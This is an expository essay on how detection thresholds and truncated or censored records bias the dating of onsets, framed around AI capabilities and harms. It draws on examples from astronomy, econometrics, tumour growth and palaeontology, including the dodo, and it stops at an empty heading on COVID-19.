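# Truncation bias in dating the onset of AI capabilities and harms

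## How a detection threshold shifts an apparent starting date

Truncation bias in dating an onset is the error that arises when a test or register misses an effect while it is still small. The first record then comes later than the actual onset, and the growth that follows can look faster or slower than it was. Astronomers have met this problem with faint stars, palaeontologists with sparse fossils, and epidemiologists with the early cases of an outbreak. Researchers date an AI capability from the first test on which a system shows it, and a kind of harm from its first entry in an incident database. Both tests and databases miss effects below some minimum size.

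### The terms, with a leaking pipe

A water pipe starts to leak inside a wall. The hole widens slowly, and months later someone notices a stain on the plaster. The *onset* of an effect is when it first reaches a stated level, perhaps a tenth of a litre a day for this leak. The *detection threshold* is the smallest size or rate of an effect that a test or reporting system can register, which might be two litres a day for a person glancing at the wall. *First detection* is the date of the earliest record of the effect, here the day someone notices the stain. The *detection lag* is the time between onset and first detection.

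The threshold depends on how people search as well as on the instrument they use. Steel and Lamerton (1966), in *The growth rate of human tumours*, describe an experiment in which Spratt and colleagues placed small acrylic balls on the chest to imitate tumours and asked radiologists to find them on ordinary X-ray films. The radiologists found balls of 10 to 12 millimetres in any position, 6-millimetre balls only in favourable positions, and 3-millimetre balls only when they were shown exactly where to look.

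*Truncated data* are missing every case beyond some limit and include no count of the missing cases. A plumber's job book is a truncated record of leaks, because it lists only those that someone called about and doesn't show how many slow drips went unreported. In *censored data*, the analyst knows that a case beyond the limit exists but does not know its exact value. For example, when the flow to a house is too small for its meter to measure, the water company still has a line for the house and writes "below 5 litres an hour" on it.

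The water company can therefore count the houses that fall below its limit, but the plumber cannot. For this reason, *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer on regression with truncated data, treats the size of the whole population as another unknown and averages over its possible values. Real archives often mix the two forms. According to *Harmonized nitrogen and phosphorus concentrations in the Mississippi/Atchafalaya River Basin*, some monitoring organisations report a concentration below the detection limit as zero, some report it as a negative number, and some don't report it at all.

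Many limits are also less sharp than a meter's. The *selection function* is the probability that an event of a given size and date enters the record. For the job book it is close to 0 for a drip and close to 1 for a burst pipe. It can also change over time. If insurers begin to pay for call-outs, smaller leaks enter the book from that year on, and leaks seem to become more common. *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling* (Rix, Hogg and colleagues, 2021) describes how astronomers multiply the number of objects a model predicts by the selection function to get the number of entries to expect in a catalogue. For a star fainter than the survey's limit the function is 0, so the expected number of entries is 0 however many such stars the model predicts, and their absence from the catalogue is no evidence that they are rare. Astronomers have to learn the limit from outside the catalogue.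 The paper points to deeper observations of a small area, or to a detailed understanding of the instrument and of how its signals are processed into entries.

### Why an onset needs a stated level

Dating the start of the leak requires deciding how large a leak counts. A quantity that doubles every month was half its present size a month ago and a quarter two months ago. It gets smaller the further back you go but never reaches zero, so no point on the curve stands out as the start.

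Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, build this into their definition. They take the average of a series before some time t₀ as a benchmark, μ₀, choose a deviation Δ that matters in practice, and look for the first time at which the average μ(t) has moved that far:

t* = the earliest t from t₀ onwards at which |μ(t) − μ₀| ≥ Δ

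They applied the method to average daily minimum temperatures in July at Australian weather stations, using the years up to 1950 as the benchmark. At Gunnedah, the departure from the benchmark dates from 1962 if Δ is 0.5 °C, 1973 if it is 1.0 °C and 1984 if it is 1.5 °C. At Melbourne, the corresponding dates are 1950, 1972 and 1990. The search began in 1950, so the method could not have returned an earlier date than the first one for Melbourne.

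Some uncertainty about the date remains even when the level is fixed. An older method by Bücher and colleagues, which Bastian and Dette ran on the same stations, put the half-degree departure at 1952 in Gunnedah, ten years earlier than the new method did, and at 1968 in Melbourne, eighteen years later. Part of the difficulty is that the change is gradual, and the flatter the curve is where it crosses Δ, the harder it is to date the crossing precisely.

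Unlike smooth growth, some processes have a starting point that doesn't depend on a chosen level. Earlier work by Vogt and Dette, for example, assumed a series that stays constant for a time and then begins to change, so the date of the first change is a meaningful starting date.

### The lag when growth is exponential

Suppose that an effect has size x₀ at time 0 and doubles every d months. After t months its size is

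x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

A test with detection threshold c registers the effect once x(t) equals c. Dividing by x₀ gives 2^(t/d) = c/x₀, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives t/d = log₂(c/x₀). Hence

lag = d × log₂(c/x₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting level and the threshold, and the *doubling time* d is how long each doubling takes.

Suppose a success rate is 1% at month 0 and doubles every 4 months, and onset is defined as 1%. A test with a 16% detection threshold would detect the effect after four doublings, at month 16, while one with a 4% threshold would detect it after two, at month 8. Cutting the threshold to a quarter moves detection two doubling times earlier, whatever the original threshold.

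A change in the doubling time has a larger effect. If the rate doubles every 8 months instead of every 4, it takes 32 months to rise from 1% to the 16% test's threshold, instead of 16. Two effects that stood at 1% on the same day are then recorded 16 months apart, and a reader would naturally conclude that the slower one began later. Even if the slower one had stood at 1% a year before the other, it would still have been recorded second. The 4% test reduces the 16-month gap to 8 months.

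Cancer screening provides a real example. In *Growth kinetics of high-grade serous ovarian cancer*, Narayanan, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2025) assume that ultrasound can detect an ovarian tumour from about 0.5 cubic centimetres, and a test for the blood marker CA125 from about 0.015. The second threshold is about 33 times lower, a difference of about five doublings. At the median doubling time of 2.2 months that they measured for tumours of the ovaries and pelvis, the blood test would detect a tumour about 11 months earlier than ultrasound, or less if small tumours grow faster than large ones.

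Molecular biologists use the same formula in reverse, to estimate a starting amount from the time it takes to reach a threshold. In quantitative PCR, a method for measuring small amounts of DNA, a machine copies a stretch of DNA in repeated cycles and records the cycle at which the glow of a dye reaches a threshold. Ruiz-Villalba, Ruijter and van den Hoff (2021), in *Use and Misuse of Cq in qPCR Data Analysis and Reporting*, write that cycle number as the logarithm of the threshold minus the logarithm of the starting amount, divided by the logarithm of the growth per cycle. A sample that starts with 10 copies takes about 35 cycles to reach the threshold. They object that laboratories commonly report the crossing cycle without the growth rate. If the DNA multiplies by 1.7 in each cycle but a reader assumes that it doubles, the reader's estimate of the starting amount from a crossing at cycle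 28 will be about 100 times too low.

The formula also assumes continuous testing. *First detection of threshold crossing events under intermittent sensing* (2021) distinguishes when a process first crosses a threshold from when an intermittent sensor first detects it past that threshold. In the running example, the success rate reaches 8% at month 12. A tester whose test can detect an 8% success rate, but who runs it only every eight months, will record the effect at month 16, four months later than with continuous testing.

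### What happens to the growth curve

Suppose a tester runs the 16% test at months 0, 8, 16 and 24, when the true success rates are 1%, 4%, 16% and 64%. The first two rates are below the threshold, so the tester has to decide how to handle those results.

| | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 16 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 1% | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| Missed values entered as zero | 0% | 0% | 16% | 64% |
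| Missed values left out | – | – | 16% | 64% |
| Missed values entered as 16%/√2 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 16% | 64% |

Recording missed values as zeros makes smooth growth look like a jump. The recorded success rate is 0% up to month 8 and 16% at month 16. No doubling time describes that step, because doubling zero always gives zero. Steel and Lamerton credit Collins and colleagues with pointing out in 1956 that a cancerous lump that seems to appear suddenly may likewise have been growing exponentially, and quite regularly, all along.

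This is hard to detect from the average of the four results, which is 20% with the zeros and 21.25% with the true values. Leaving out the missed values raises the average to 40% but keeps the growth rate correct, since going from 16% to 64% in eight months takes two doublings of four months each. *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution* describes this upward bias in the average for analyses that exclude measurements below the detection limit.

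A common compromise is to fill the gaps with a plausible small number. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide, recommends the detection limit divided by √2, in a passage about the rare case in which some values are too low to measure. Here half the values are too low, and an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the last row has a doubling time of 10 months when the true one is 4. The same threshold can therefore make growth look too abrupt or too slow, depending on how the values below it are recorded.

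An analyst who keeps only the two good results can also project them backwards to estimate the beginning. If there is no noise (near a threshold, noise lets lucky results in and keeps unlucky ones out), an exponential through 16% and 64% passes through 4% at month 8 and 1% at month 0, which is correct. A straight line through the same two points rises by 6 percentage points a month and reaches zero at month 13.3. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, puts the 1% level at month 5.5. All three curves fit the two points exactly, but their estimates of the beginning span more than a year. The exponential gives the correct date only because the example assumes exponential growth, which cannot continue for long because the success rate would pass 100% before month 27.

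Narayanan and colleagues used pairs of CT scans, typically taken a month apart, to estimate how long before the first scan each patient's tumour had been a single cell. Assuming a constant doubling time, they estimated that tumours of the ovaries and pelvis were 66.1 months old at the first scan (95% confidence interval 44.5 to 98.1). Assuming a Gompertz curve, in which a tumour grows fast while small and then slows down, the estimate was 20.4 months (13.6 to 30.6). The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of curve mattered more than the statistical uncertainty within either model. Two scans of one patient give a growth rate but cannot show how that rate has changed, and Narayanan and colleagues chose the Gompertz curve mainly because of earlier studies. Their own data gave it some support, since smaller tumours grew faster than larger ones, though the difference was statistically significant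 at only one of the two body sites they examined.

Steel and Lamerton explained in 1966 why projections of a tumour's growth back to its start are fragile. A detectable tumour contains between one and ten billion cells, so the projection covers about thirty doublings. Doctors can usually observe at best a 20-fold to 100-fold change in volume, or between four and seven doublings. That is enough to estimate the slope of the growth curve and perhaps its bend, but if the curve bends, many different formulas fit the observed part.

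### Limits on size, on time and at the top of a test

In the running example, the early values are missing because the effect was too small to detect. Waiting does not recover them, so the 1% from month 0 stays out of the record unless someone goes back with a more sensitive test. The lower limit of a test scale is its *floor*, the level below which the test cannot distinguish one system from another.

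A limit on time hides recent events of any size, because their reports have not yet arrived. This is called *right truncation*. For example, if a plumber writes up the job book at the end of each month, a pipe that bursts on the fifth will not be in the book on the tenth, however large the leak. Until the missing reports come in, recent growth looks slower than it was.

A test can't distinguish between effects above the top of its scale, called its *ceiling*. If the ceiling in the example is 50%, the tester should record the result for month 24 as "50% or more", which is accurate but censored. If the tester records "50%" instead, the doubling time between months 16 and 24 will appear to be 4.9 months rather than 4, and growth will appear to have stopped in all later results.

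A levelling-off can also be real, and the curve alone may not show whether it is. *Analysis of qPCR Data* (Ruijter and van den Hoff, 2025) describes amplification curves that are flat at both ends. In the early cycles the DNA is already multiplying exponentially, but its glow is too weak to stand out from the background. In the late cycles the glow stays constant because the reaction's ingredients have run short and the growth itself has slowed. The paper also describes an extreme case, a sample with so much target DNA that it glows near the maximum from the first cycles. The software subtracts that early glow as background, so the corrected curve never reaches the threshold and the laboratory may conclude that the target is absent.

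## Correcting samples that lack everything below a limit, 1922–1979

If an astronomer lists every star that looks brighter than a certain limit, the average star on the list emits more light than the average star in space. A star that emits 100 times as much light as another looks equally bright from ten times as far away, so if stars fill space evenly, the list draws the brighter kind from a thousand times the volume. Astronomers call this the *Malmquist bias*, after the Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist, who published a general formula for it in 1920 and 1922. Teerikorpi (2015), in *Eddington-Malmquist bias in a cosmological context*, credits Arthur Eddington with a special case of the formula in 1914.

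Astronomers express brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which smaller numbers mean brighter objects and a step of 1 is a factor of about 2.5. An object's absolute magnitude is the magnitude it would have at a standard distance, so it measures how luminous the object really is. Suppose that the absolute magnitudes of a class of stars follow a normal distribution with mean M₀ and standard deviation σ. For stars spread evenly through space, Eddington's formula gives

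mean in the catalogue = M₀ − 1.382σ²

With σ = 1 the catalogue average is 1.4 magnitudes too bright, a factor of about 3.6 in light.

Eddington used the formula to test Hertzsprung and Russell's recent proposal that stars divide into giants and dwarfs. Astronomers had picked some of the stars for brightness and others for nearness, so the two ways of picking might have produced the two groups. Among stars of type M the gap was 11 magnitudes, and selection alone would produce a gap that large only if σ were almost 3. Russell's figure for σ was 1.14, for which the formula gives a shift of only 1.8 magnitudes. Eddington concluded that selection could not explain the division.

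Malmquist's general formula replaces the constant 1.382 with the rate at which the logarithm of the number of stars rises with apparent magnitude, which astronomers can measure from their own counts. That rate depends on how the stars are distributed. If their density falls with the cube of distance, for instance, the bias disappears. *Distances and absolute magnitudes from trigonometric parallaxes* works through the case of stars in a flat disk and warns that the classical correction should not be "blindly applied". The paper's warning covers any population whose true distribution differs from the assumed one.

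A brightness limit also creates a false trend with distance. *The Ups and Downs of the Hubble Constant* demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated objects within 40 megaparsecs (about 130 million light years). At every distance, their absolute magnitudes have a mean of −18 and a standard deviation of 2. Removing the objects fainter than apparent magnitude 13 leaves a sample in which more distant objects are more luminous and more alike. Astronomers often call this trend Malmquist bias too. Teerikorpi finds that a little misleading, because Malmquist's formula compares stars of equal apparent brightness, not stars at equal distances.

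### The average of the cases that pass

The size of the false trend follows from a formula for the normal distribution. If a quantity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and only values above c enter the record, then

mean of the recorded values = μ + σ × λ((c − μ)/σ)

The function λ, called the *inverse Mills ratio*, is the height of the standard normal curve at a point divided by the area under the curve beyond that point. It gives how far the average recorded case lies above the true mean, in standard deviations. When the limit is far below the mean, nearly every case is recorded and λ is close to 0. It rises to 0.80 when the limit is at the mean and half the cases are recorded, and to 1.53 when the limit is one standard deviation above the mean and 16% are recorded.

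At 40 megaparsecs, the simulated objects pass the cut only if they are brighter than absolute magnitude −20, one standard deviation brighter than the mean of all the simulated objects. By the formula, those that pass average about −21, three magnitudes brighter than that mean. At 10 megaparsecs, the error is only one magnitude.

In the simulation, the true average stays the same while the limit becomes harder to pass with distance. The opposite case is a growing effect with a fixed detection threshold. Suppose the effect's true mean is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four successive periods, individual cases vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.

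| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of cases above the threshold | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Mean of the recorded cases | 1.53 | 1.80 | 2.29 | 3.06 |
| Standard deviation of the recorded cases | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Mean with misses entered as zero | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.92 | 2.99 |

A straight line fitted to the means of the recorded cases rises by 0.51 per period instead of 1, so growth looks about half as fast as it was. The error comes from the early periods, when only exceptional cases pass the detection threshold. The true mean was 0 in period 0, but the line, extended backwards, reaches 0 about 2.8 periods earlier. An analyst who projects back from the recorded cases can therefore date the beginning too early, even though the threshold makes the first record late.

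The recorded cases in period 0 are also unusually similar, with a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1. The simulated objects show the same narrowing at large distances. This narrowing is a warning sign of truncation, but an analyst needs other evidence to be sure, since early cases may really have been alike.

Entering the misses as zeros gives a slope of 0.93, which is close to the true slope only because of where the scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every value, so that the true means run from 10 to 13 and the threshold is 11, raises the slope with zeros to 3.7, almost four times the true rate. Zeros produced a jump in the 1-4-16-64 example for the same reason. Leaving the misses out gives 0.51 on either scale.

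Econometricians found that these errors follow simple rules when the explanatory variables in a regression are themselves normally distributed. *Tobit Models* (Amemiya 1982) reports two such results. Goldberger showed that leaving out the misses shrinks every slope towards zero by the same factor. Greene showed that entering every miss at the threshold multiplies each slope by the share of cases that pass, so dividing by that share corrects it. In the example, entering the misses as 1 gives a slope of 0.65. With equal numbers of cases in each period, 62% pass, and the corrected slope is 1.04, close to the true slope even though the four periods do not form a normal distribution. Amemiya still advises against relying on the rule when the distribution is unknown. In a non-normal example of Goldberger's, leaving out the misses gave estimates of 1.11 and 0.89 for two slopes that were both truly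 1.

### Building the limit into the likelihood

A more general repair is to state the probability of the data correctly. Statisticians estimate an unknown mean by asking how probable each candidate value would have made the observations. This probability is the *likelihood*, and the best estimate is the candidate that makes it largest. For a value y from a complete sample, the likelihood is f(y), the height of the assumed distribution at y. In a truncated sample, y could only have appeared if it was above c, so its likelihood is

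f(y) / (1 − F(c))

where F(c) is the probability of a value below c.

For example, an analyst might have one recorded value of 1.5, with a threshold of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At 1.5, the curve with mean 1 is 2.7 times as high as the curve with mean 0, so without the division the analyst would favour a mean of 1. But half of all cases pass the threshold if the mean is 1, and only 16% do if it is 0. Dividing each curve's height by the share of cases that pass puts the mean of 0 slightly ahead, by 1.16 to 1.

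The economist James Tobin had better data when he studied household spending on durable goods in 1958. Many of the households had bought nothing in the period, but they were still in his sample, so he knew how many fell below the limit and what their circumstances were. He assumed that each household had an underlying inclination to buy, which led to a purchase only if it was high enough. In Tobin's likelihood, each purchase contributes f(y), and each household that bought nothing contributes F(c), the probability of a value below the limit. According to Amemiya, Tobin applied this to 735 households, relating the share of income spent on durables to the age of the head of the household and to the household's liquid assets. The model is called *Tobit*, after Tobin and an older method called probit. Economists used it little until the 1970s, when large surveys of individual households and faster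 computers made it practical.

If the analyst has five misses as well as the recorded value of 1.5, the evidence for a mean of 0 over a mean of 1 rises from 1.16:1 to about 5:1, because each miss has a probability of 84% under a mean of 0 and 50% under a mean of 1. Amemiya shows that Tobin's likelihood is always the product of the truncated likelihood of the recorded values and the likelihood of a probit model, which uses only whether each case passed. Here the pattern of one pass and five misses contributes 4.3:1, and the size of the recorded value contributes the remaining 1.16:1.

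Both likelihoods require the analyst to know the threshold and to assume the shape of the distribution. Tobin used a normal distribution.

### Methods without an assumed distribution

In 1971 the astronomer Donald Lynden-Bell published a method for truncated data that does not assume a shape for the underlying distribution. He applied it to quasars (extremely luminous, distant objects) from a catalogue of radio sources. The method compares each object only with others that could have entered the catalogue at that object's luminosity.

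A hypothetical catalogue contains four galaxies. Two are near, where anything with a luminosity above 1 is visible, and they have luminosities of 2 and 4. Two are far away, where the limit is 3, and they have luminosities of 5 and 6. The estimate at 2 leaves out the far galaxies, because a far galaxy that faint could not have entered the catalogue. One of the two near galaxies has a luminosity of 2, so the estimate is that half of all galaxies are more luminous than 2, rather than the three quarters seen in the catalogue. The estimate at 4 includes the far galaxies, because a galaxy of that luminosity would be visible at their distance. One of the three galaxies with a luminosity of at least 4 has exactly that luminosity, so an estimated two thirds of the remaining half, or a third of all galaxies, are more luminous than 4.

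MIT's *Truncation, the Lynden-Bell estimator, and galaxy data* (2012) writes the rule as a product with one factor for each recorded value s. Each factor is 1 minus the fraction of cases that equal s, among the cases that have a value of at least s and whose own limit lies below s. *Quasar standardization* (2022) describes this rule as the only estimator that maximises the likelihood of such data without assuming a distribution. Schmidt's older method, from 1968, weights each object by the volume in which it would be visible. It tends to give too few faint objects in a textbook comparison that the paper cites.

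The analyst must know the limit that applied to each case, and luminosity must be unrelated to that limit, which here means unrelated to distance. For a record of events over time, this means assuming that the typical size of an event did not change as the threshold changed, and an analyst who wants to measure growth cannot assume that. The method also cannot recover anything below the lowest limit in the data. According to MIT's notes, the faint end of the galaxy distribution is very hard to estimate, and a sample with a brightness limit cannot give the total number of galaxies.

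The catalogue Lynden-Bell used consisted of strong radio sources, but his corrected distribution of quasars rose steeply towards those with weak radio emission. This agreed with separate observations that most quasars are radio quiet.

Kaplan and Meier had published the counterpart for censored data in 1958. Their method estimates how long something lasts when some cases drop out before the study ends. Suppose a town watches ten water pipes. One fails in the first year, and the owners of three others then replace them while rebuilding their kitchens. In the second year, one of the remaining six fails. The estimated chance that a pipe survives both years is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%. Leaving out the three replaced pipes would give 71%, and counting them as survivors would give 80%. The estimate would be too high if the owners had replaced pipes because they looked rusty, since the remaining six would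 then be sounder than the ones replaced. The same calculation, with the scale reversed, works for measurements that a laboratory reports as "below the limit".

In 1976 Bruce Turnbull extended the approach to events that observers can place only between two dates. If a test fails at month a and succeeds at month b, the case contributes F(b) − F(a) to the likelihood, which is the probability of a crossing in that interval. Turnbull's procedure starts with a guess at the distribution of crossing dates, spreads each case over its interval in proportion to that guess, recalculates the distribution, and repeats until the result stops changing. The tester from the previous section who ran a test every eight months would enter "between months 8 and 16" instead of "month 16", and would need the dates of both the last failure and the first success to do so.

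### Heckman's two steps

Often a case is missing for reasons only partly related to its size. Economists who studied women's wages in the 1970s, for example, had wage data only for women with jobs. Having children might affect whether a woman takes a job without affecting the wage employers would offer her. Even then, mothers' wages can differ from other women's in data on working women alone, because the mothers who took jobs may have had unusually good or bad offers.

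In *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1977; article version 1979), James Heckman treated selection bias as a missing-variable problem. The regression omits the average effect of selection on each recorded case. In the first step of his correction, the analyst uses every case, recorded or not, to estimate the probability that a case with given characteristics enters the record, then uses that probability to calculate a value of λ for each recorded case. In the second step, the analyst adds λ to the regression as an explanatory variable, which removes the bias if the model is right.

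In Tobin's model, the same unmeasured causes determine both the size of an effect and whether it passes the limit. Heckman's method allows the causes of size and the causes of selection to differ and to be only partly correlated, but the analyst normally assumes that the unmeasured causes follow a joint normal distribution. The method also works poorly without a measured variable that affects selection but not size. Where most cases are missing, the correction term λ is nearly a straight line, which makes it hard to separate from an ordinary trend in a regression. It is 0.80 when the limit is at the mean, and 1.53, 2.37 and 3.28 when the limit is one, two and three standard deviations above the mean.

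The first step requires data on the characteristics of the missing cases. A truncated sample doesn't include this data, so the probability that a case enters the record has to come from another source.

### Wrong and drifting thresholds

Amemiya notes that an unknown threshold does no harm in a Tobit regression if it is the same for every case, because the constant term absorbs it. If the threshold differs between cases, the analyst needs to know each value. Otherwise the model is, in Amemiya's words, "not generally estimable".

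Guessing too low a threshold leaves part of the bias. If an analyst of the four-period example applies the truncated likelihood with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1, the corrected slope is about 0.67, which recovers only a third of the growth lost to truncation. Setting the threshold too high is safer, because the analyst can discard everything below 1.5, apply the likelihood with c = 1.5, and still get the right slope, though from fewer cases.

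Astronomers have disputed a real case of this kind involving gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, violent flashes from distant galaxies. Yu and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the bursts had been more luminous in the early universe. They used Efron and Petrosian's extension of Lynden-Bell's method, which tests for a trend with distance before estimating the distribution. For each burst, the test selects the bursts that are at least as luminous and lie within the greatest distance at which that burst would be visible. If luminosity has no trend with distance, the burst is equally likely to have any rank by distance within this group.

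Bryant, Osborne and Shahmoradi (2020), in *How unbiased statistical methods lead to biased scientific discoveries*, repeated the test on the same 127 bursts. With the detection threshold that Yu and colleagues had assumed for the Swift satellite, they rejected constant luminosity at 5.4 standard deviations. With a threshold ten times higher, they found no evidence of a trend. In a second study's sample of 81 bursts, evidence of 5 standard deviations disappeared when they raised the threshold fourfold. A higher threshold leaves fewer bursts, which by itself weakens the evidence. But Bryant and colleagues also distrusted the lower threshold because recorded bursts became scarce well above it, as they would if the satellite were already missing many of them.

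Swift's chance of detecting a burst falls gradually as bursts get fainter, because its software checks about 25,000 combinations of duration, energy and detector area every second for short flashes alone. No single number can therefore describe its threshold. Yu and colleagues had supported their result with simulated bursts that resembled the real ones, but they had built the simulation from their estimated trend and assumed threshold. The resemblance showed that their calculation was self-consistent but could not test the threshold. Astronomers still use the method. *Cosmological evolution of fast radio bursts and its rapid decline* (2026) separates its bursts at chosen flux limits of 0.2 and 0.5 jansky, a unit of radio brightness.

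A changing threshold can produce a trend in the record even when the underlying cases stay the same. Suppose the true mean stays at 0 for four periods, with a standard deviation of 1, while the threshold falls from 2 to 1, 0 and −1. The share of cases recorded rises from 2% to 84%, and the average recorded case falls from 2.37 to 0.29. An analyst who assumes a constant threshold would report that the effect became 37 times as common and much milder.

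### Why misses belong in the record

Even with the right threshold, a truncated sample provides little information about the cases below it. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the recorded cases average 1.53. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would produce that average, with 84% of cases missing. So would one with mean −5.6 and standard deviation 2, with 99.95% missing. The recorded cases would have a standard deviation of 0.45 under the first distribution and 0.50 under the second, a difference often too small to detect with a hundred recorded cases. A rough count of the missing cases would distinguish the two, since there are about five for every recorded case under the first distribution and more than two thousand under the second.

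Recording misses still helps when the analyst already knows the standard deviation. In period 0 of the example, a censored sample contains 47% of the information about the mean that complete measurements would give, and a truncated sample contains 3%. By period 3, when almost every test passes, the figures are 99.7% and 87%. Recording misses therefore helps most early on, when nearly every test fails and a tester might see the least reason to do it.

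A failed test is useful for this purpose only if testers report its date, what they examined, and the smallest effect the test could have detected. Stata, a widely used statistics program, lets analysts enter a separate limit for each observation, so they can analyze old and insensitive tests together with newer ones. If testers report only "not found", analysts again face thresholds that vary in unknown ways.

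Some records, such as the plumber's job book, have no failed tests to keep. To learn how many leaks the book misses, someone would have to inspect the walls of randomly chosen houses with an instrument whose detection limit is known.

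## Estimating a beginning from the earliest finds, 1982–2021

Palaeontologists can use the spacing between a species' known fossils to estimate how long the species existed before the oldest one and after the youngest.

In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that gaps in the fossil record can make a sudden extinction look gradual. Suppose two species die out on the same day, and collectors find the common one about once in every metre of rock and the rare one about once in every 20 metres. On average, the last fossil of the common species will lie 1 metre below the extinction level and that of the rare species 20 metres below it, so the rare species will seem to have vanished first. Palaeontologists call this the *Signor–Lipps effect*. The coelacanth, a fish, is an extreme case. Its fossils stop in the Cretaceous period, more than 65 million years ago, but someone caught a live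 one in 1938.

First appearances have the same problem in reverse. The oldest known fossil of a species is younger than the species itself, and species that arose together seem to appear one by one, with the rare ones last. Some palaeontologists call this the Sppil–Rongis effect, which is "Signor–Lipps" spelled backwards.

### Strauss and Sadler's interval

Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, assumed that finds are scattered randomly and with equal density over the whole time a species lived in an area. The oldest find is then the maximum-likelihood estimate of the beginning, but it is always too late. The average error equals the average gap between finds, so moving the estimate back by that amount removes the bias. Ten finds have nine gaps between them, so the estimate moves back by a ninth of the observed range.

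An interval takes one more step, for which Gingerich and Uhen, in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*, give a short derivation. They wanted to date the origin of the earliest whales. Let R be the time between the oldest and youngest of n finds, and L the unknown time between the true beginning and the youngest find. The other n − 1 finds could have fallen anywhere within L. The chance that all of them fell within R of the youngest one is (R/L) multiplied by itself n − 1 times, or (R/L)^(n−1). The longer L is, the smaller this chance becomes. For a confidence level C, the interval ends where the chance has fallen to 1 − C, which gives

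extension = R × [(1 − C)^(−1/(n−1)) − 1]

With ten finds, the 95% confidence interval extends back beyond the oldest find by about 40% of the observed range. When there are few finds, their number strongly affects the length of the interval.

| Number of finds | 95% extension, as a multiple of the observed range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

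Strauss and Sadler tried the method on ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid, from Seymour Island in Antarctica. One form had 16 finds, the highest at 1,147 metres in the rock sequence, and another had 8, the highest at 1,091 metres. If each form died out at its highest find, the second disappeared 56 metres below the first. With at least 90% confidence, the true difference lay between −4 and 133 metres. That range barely includes zero, so the two could have died out together, but the test had low power with so few finds and doesn't show that they did. The finds came from an earlier collection by the geologist Carlos Macellari. Sadler later mapped the upper part of the same rocks and found ammonites above their recorded limits. This was one reason for calculating the intervals, although palaeontologists disputed what the highest ammonites meant.

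### When the earliest finds are the rarest

Marshall (1990) writes in *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges* that the interval's most important assumptions are that the finds are randomly distributed and that collectors searched the whole range equally hard. Anything that starts small and grows breaks the first assumption, because it leaves few traces at the beginning. Solow warns in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed* that when finds thin out towards an endpoint, the interval can contain the true endpoint far less often than its stated confidence level.

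Suppose an effect begins at month 0, doubles every four months and is reported at a rate proportional to its size. An analyst has ten reports from the first 24 months, about half of which are expected to come from the last four. In a representative set, the ten reports divide the expected total into eleven equal parts, which puts the first at month 11.0 and the last at month 23.5. The 95% extension is 4.9 months, so the interval reaches back only to month 6.1. Over many random sets of ten reports, the nominal 95% interval would contain month 0 about 29% of the time. Even if the rate of reports rose linearly from zero, the interval would contain month 0 only 53% of the time.

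More reports from the late months make this worse, because they raise the number of reports, n, and so shorten the estimated extension before the earliest one, but add almost no information about the months when reports were rare.

### Optimal linear estimation and the dodo

David Roberts and Andrew Solow faced the same difficulty in 2003, when they estimated the date of the dodo's extinction. The last confirmed sighting on Mauritius was in 1662, 24 years after the one before it. Sightings had clearly become less frequent, so a formula that assumed a steady rate would understate the uncertainty in the extinction date.

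Their method, *optimal linear estimation*, uses a result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. The few most extreme values in a complete record have roughly the same joint distribution, known as the Weibull form, whatever distribution the whole record follows. An analyst can therefore ignore all but the sightings nearest the end of the record.

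Roberts and Solow took the ten most recent confirmed sightings, from 1598 to 1662. Writing them as T₁ (the latest) to T₁₀ (the earliest), they first estimated a shape parameter from the spacing:

ν = (1/9) × the sum, from i = 2 to 9, of ln[(T₁ − T₁₀)/(T₁ − Tᵢ)]

In a large sample, the estimated shape parameter is near 1 if the rate of sightings is steady, and lower if sightings become rarer towards the end. For the dodo it was 0.39. This parameter determines the weight given to each sighting. The weights add up to 1 and minimise the expected squared error of the weighted sum of the sighting dates, which is the estimated date of extinction.

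The 1662 sighting gets a weight of about 1.02. The weights fall from 0.26 for 1638 to 0.08 for 1601, and the 1598 sighting has a weight of −1.09. This negative weight allows the weighted sum to be later than the last sighting. The sum is 1690, with a 95% confidence interval of 1669 to 1797. Strauss and Sadler's formula, with the same 2.5% risk of error at the late end, would have ended the interval at 1694.

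Optimal linear estimation, applied to the ten representative reports from the growing effect, puts the beginning at month 5.5, with a 95% limit almost ten months before month 0. The interval now includes the true date, but it is very wide, and the estimate is still more than five months late.

Researchers later found archival records that offer a check on the dodo estimate. Hume and Prys-Jones (2005), in *New discoveries from the Mascarene Islands*, report letters in which Hubert Hugo, the governor of Mauritius, described taking dodos in 1673, and journal entries in which his successor, Isaac Lamotius, mentioned hunters bringing back dodos as late as 1688. National Geographic's *The dodo is dead long live the dodo* concludes that the estimate of 1690 was "probably not far off". But Cheke had argued that the dodo died out in the 1660s and that settlers then used its name for another flightless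 bird, the red rail. *The Dodo and the Red Hen* quotes Hugo as writing that no Dutch resident could truly claim to have seen a dodo, which is hard to reconcile with his letters. If Cheke is right, the later records are not evidence about dodos, and the true extinction date is before the start of the interval.

Evidence from one bird could not validate the method anyway. Worsfold, Clements and colleagues describe methods of this kind as "widely applied but poorly tested" in *Experimentally testing the accuracy of an extinction estimator*.

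### Dating the first COVID-19 cases

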